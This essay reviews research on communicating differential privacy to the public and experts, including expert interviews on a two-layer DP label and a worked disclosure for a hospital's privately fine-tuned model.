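Karegar, Alaqra and Fischer-Hübner (2022), in *Exploring User-Suitable Metaphors for Differentially Private Data Analyses*, tested metaphors such as blurring a photograph. According to later summaries, metaphors can help people see that more noise means more privacy and less accuracy, but they can also mislead. People who mistakenly associated differential privacy with encryption tended to trust it more.

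The evidence on whether pictures help readers is mixed. Xiong, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models*, tested illustrations of the local, central and "shuffler" settings on 595 people. In the shuffler setting, an intermediary mixes up people's noisy reports before the company receives them. People who understood the settings preferred stronger protection when a company would profit from their data. Smart and colleagues describe comprehension in that study as less than ideal, particularly for the local setting. *Visualizing Differential Privacy* reports that infographics improved understanding compared with text, and lists helping people share highly sensitive information as a further benefit. Increased sharing is a doubtful benefit unless the people who shared were also the ones who understood.

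### The newest studies

Recent work has moved towards text, which is closer to the data language models learn from, but it mostly measures attitudes rather than understanding. *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) used short stories about sharing protected text, varying ε, the privatization method and the reason for collecting the data. Its values of ε ranged from 20 to infinity, where infinity means no protection.

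*Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (November 2026) asked 294 people to choose which of several rewritten texts seemed most private. The researchers didn't define privacy because they wanted people's "natural judgment about what feels private". They then used the answers in a case study on aligning a language model with these preferences. This could make protected text more acceptable, but a text that feels private because it contains no names can still reveal its author to a colleague.

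In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2026) asked people who analyze data to think aloud while reading the documentation for Wikipedia page-view statistics, some protected with DP and some with rounding. Participants then used the data to answer questions, which is a more demanding test than asking them whether a statement seems clear.

### What experts want to know

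For *We Need a Standard*, Onyinye Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 DP experts from 10 organizations between May and August 2024. One of the researchers, Joseph Near, led NIST's guidelines. The experts named nine categories of information a DP label should include. They also said whether each item they had views on mattered to the public and to technical readers. In the table, ε and δ belong to one category.

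| Information | Matters to the public | Matters to technical readers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy parameters: ε | 8 of 10 experts | 9 of 10 |
| Privacy parameters: δ | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Privacy unit | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Utility, or how accurate the results remain | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mechanism, such as the type of noise | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Algorithm settings, such as the clipping limit | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
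| Deployment model, such as local or central | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Results of attack tests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Meaning of the guarantee, as limits on an attacker's errors | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Other, such as the software and any public data used | Not rated | Not rated |

Many of the experts thought that discussions of DP overemphasize ε. "Everything besides epsilon is overlooked," said one. Seven said that people overlook the privacy unit, and one called it "the one technical thing I would like the general public to understand". This expert also thought that having to state the unit would make companies more careful, since some claim to protect each user when they only protect each device.

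The only expert who rated the meaning of the guarantee thought it was too difficult for the public. The results of Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that it is not, because giving the odds that a manager will guess wrong or right is a simple version of that meaning.

### Where the experts disagree

The ε values that the experts considered acceptable ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five experts preferred values of 4 or less. One said that above 10 there is "basically no privacy", while another would accept 20 for data with many variables. Some suggested a label that colors ε green, yellow or red, but this would first require an agreed scale.

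The experts disagree about δ more than they appear to. One would leave it off a public label on the grounds that there is already a consensus about it, but another suggested setting it to 1/√n, and a third to 1/(n · log n). When n is a million people, 1/√n is 0.001 and 1/(n · log n) is about 0.00000007 (with a natural logarithm), nearly 14,000 times smaller. A δ of 0.001 is far above the usual limit of 1/n, so readers need to see δ, or at least a warning when it is too large.

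They also disagreed about whether to tell the public how accurate the results remain. People may be more willing to contribute if they know their data will be useful, and having to publish accuracy figures "keeps algorithm developers honest", as one expert put it. Others replied that accuracy doesn't matter to someone concerned about privacy, or that companies could use it to argue for weaker protection. In the workplace survey by Nanayakkara and colleagues, some participants wanted their answer to count, which supports disclosing accuracy when people have a stake in the result.

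### The prototype label

Dibia and colleagues proposed a two-layer label, with a summary for everyone and technical details for those who want them. All 12 experts liked the idea of layers, though the researchers had raised it first. Two wanted a third layer for people in between, such as demographers. The World Wide Web Consortium has started to write for a similar group. Its February draft explains what non-specialists should consider when they review a DP system, according to CADE's *W3C publishes draft guidance to help non-experts assess differential privacy systems* (2026). *Centering Policy and Practice* (Cummings and Sarathy, 2024) likewise recommends different explanations for different groups.

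The interactive prototype, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, has a row for each category, with a value that the reader can expand into an explanation. For example, the row for ε contains "2.0" and expands to a sentence about privacy and accuracy, along with a warning that values above 20 are not ideal. The rows for attack tests and the meaning of the guarantee contain "None" and a recommendation to add them.

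The label's example values are inconsistent. It gives ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁷ but also ρ = 3.85, which the standard formula converts to an ε of about 19.6 at that δ. It describes the mechanism as Laplace noise but lists a learning rate, which belongs to model training. The privacy unit is one user's data from one day, which falls in the range marked "non-ideal" on the label. Dibia and colleagues present the prototype only as an illustration, so these errors do no harm, but they show that a label can be wrong even when every field is filled in.

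The prototype also uses a lock icon for ε and green for the most important items. Smart and colleagues had dropped their lock icons, and their participants disagreed about whether green meant "safe" or "go". Dibia and colleagues haven't yet tested the prototype on users. None of the studies above tested whether lay readers understand a privacy unit, δ or a gap such as unprotected pretraining. None of the scenarios with explanations of DP involved a trained model.

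Differential privacy statements need to be tested with technical readers too, because even experts in the practitioner study of the DP registry mistook a measure of disclosure for a measure of quality.

### A short statement and the long one behind it

Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes an open model on its patients' notes to draft discharge letters, and then publishes the model. Its public statement could combine the odds, the list of people who can still see the data and a sentence about the process:

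> We trained this model on notes about 400,000 patients. We added random changes during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one patient. Suppose someone uses the model to guess whether your notes were included. That person would think they were with up to 69 of 100 possible versions of the model if your notes were included, and with 31 of 100 if they were not. These random changes do not protect our own files, which staff, hackers or police with a court order might still see. They also do not protect information about you on the web pages that the original model learned from.

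The technical layer behind it could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Setting | Central: the hospital group holds the notes and adds the noise |
| Coverage | One fine-tuning run, but not the pretraining on web text |
| Output | The final parameters |
| Privacy unit | All notes under one patient number, up to 20 |
| Neighbouring datasets | Add or remove one patient number |
| Method | DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and numerical accounting |
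| Strength | μ = 1, with a regret below 0.01 (ε = 5.4 at δ = 10⁻⁷) |
| Tuning | Three trial runs on the same notes, each with μ = 1, not counted |
| Attack test | At 1% false alarms, found 2% of planted patients (the limit is 9.2%) |

The odds in the short version are calculated from μ. With Gaussian noise, the attacker's balanced guess is wrong with probability Φ(−μ/2), or 31%, and right the other 69% of the time. An auditor could still refute the short version with an attack that found more than 69% of the patients at a 31% false-alarm rate, but no attack could refute the phrase "the gold standard".

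But the short version gives only one point on the trade-off curve. It omits the 9.2% limit at 1% false alarms, which matters more to the patients whom an attacker could identify with some confidence.

The short version also leaves out the patient number. Someone the hospital registered twice has a μ of up to 2, so the odds become 16 and 84. Counting the three trial runs in full would have the same effect, since √(4 × 1²) = 2. That count is pessimistic, however, because the hospital published only one of the four models. The short version also gives no evidence that the software worked as described.

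Some readers would probably still mistake "69 of 100" for the chance that a stranger reads their notes, though it concerns only whether their notes were included. The researchers tested the odds and the list of leaks separately, so the hospital would have to find out whether people can understand both together.

### Do lay readers need a statement at all?

The public layer of a disclosure may be a waste of effort if differential privacy is so hard to explain. People take medicines without reading the clinical trials because regulators have read them. Similarly, an expert can catch a misleading privacy unit that hardly any patient would notice. Smart and colleagues warn against burdening individuals as privacy policies do, and suggest that advocacy groups could use labels to recommend projects. Many people whose data trains a model also have no decision to make, because the developer scraped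 their posts without asking.

But consent depends on what people believe they are agreeing to. In the surveys by Cummings and colleagues, people concerned about the police were more willing to share their data when told there was no risk of police access, but being told the risk was low made them no more willing than being told it was high. The "almost no risk" description led more people to believe they were protected from police access, which central DP doesn't prevent. A patient who shared records on that basis would have agreed to something the hospital wasn't offering, even if a regulator read the technical statement correctly.

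Experts also cannot decide how much risk someone else should accept. They disagree about ε, and the employee who fears retaliation has more to lose than a colleague who likes the manager. Participants in the odds study shared less as ε rose, so lay people can use this information when they get it in a form they understand.

The reply is strongest where a developer asks people for their data or advertises DP to them. It is weaker for scraped data, where nobody was asked for consent and a public statement can't create it, though the statement could still help someone decide whether to object. Where a developer has nothing accurate to tell the public, it is better to say nothing than to use a slogan. The people in Cummings's survey who read no description had lower expectations, which were closer to the truth for central DP.
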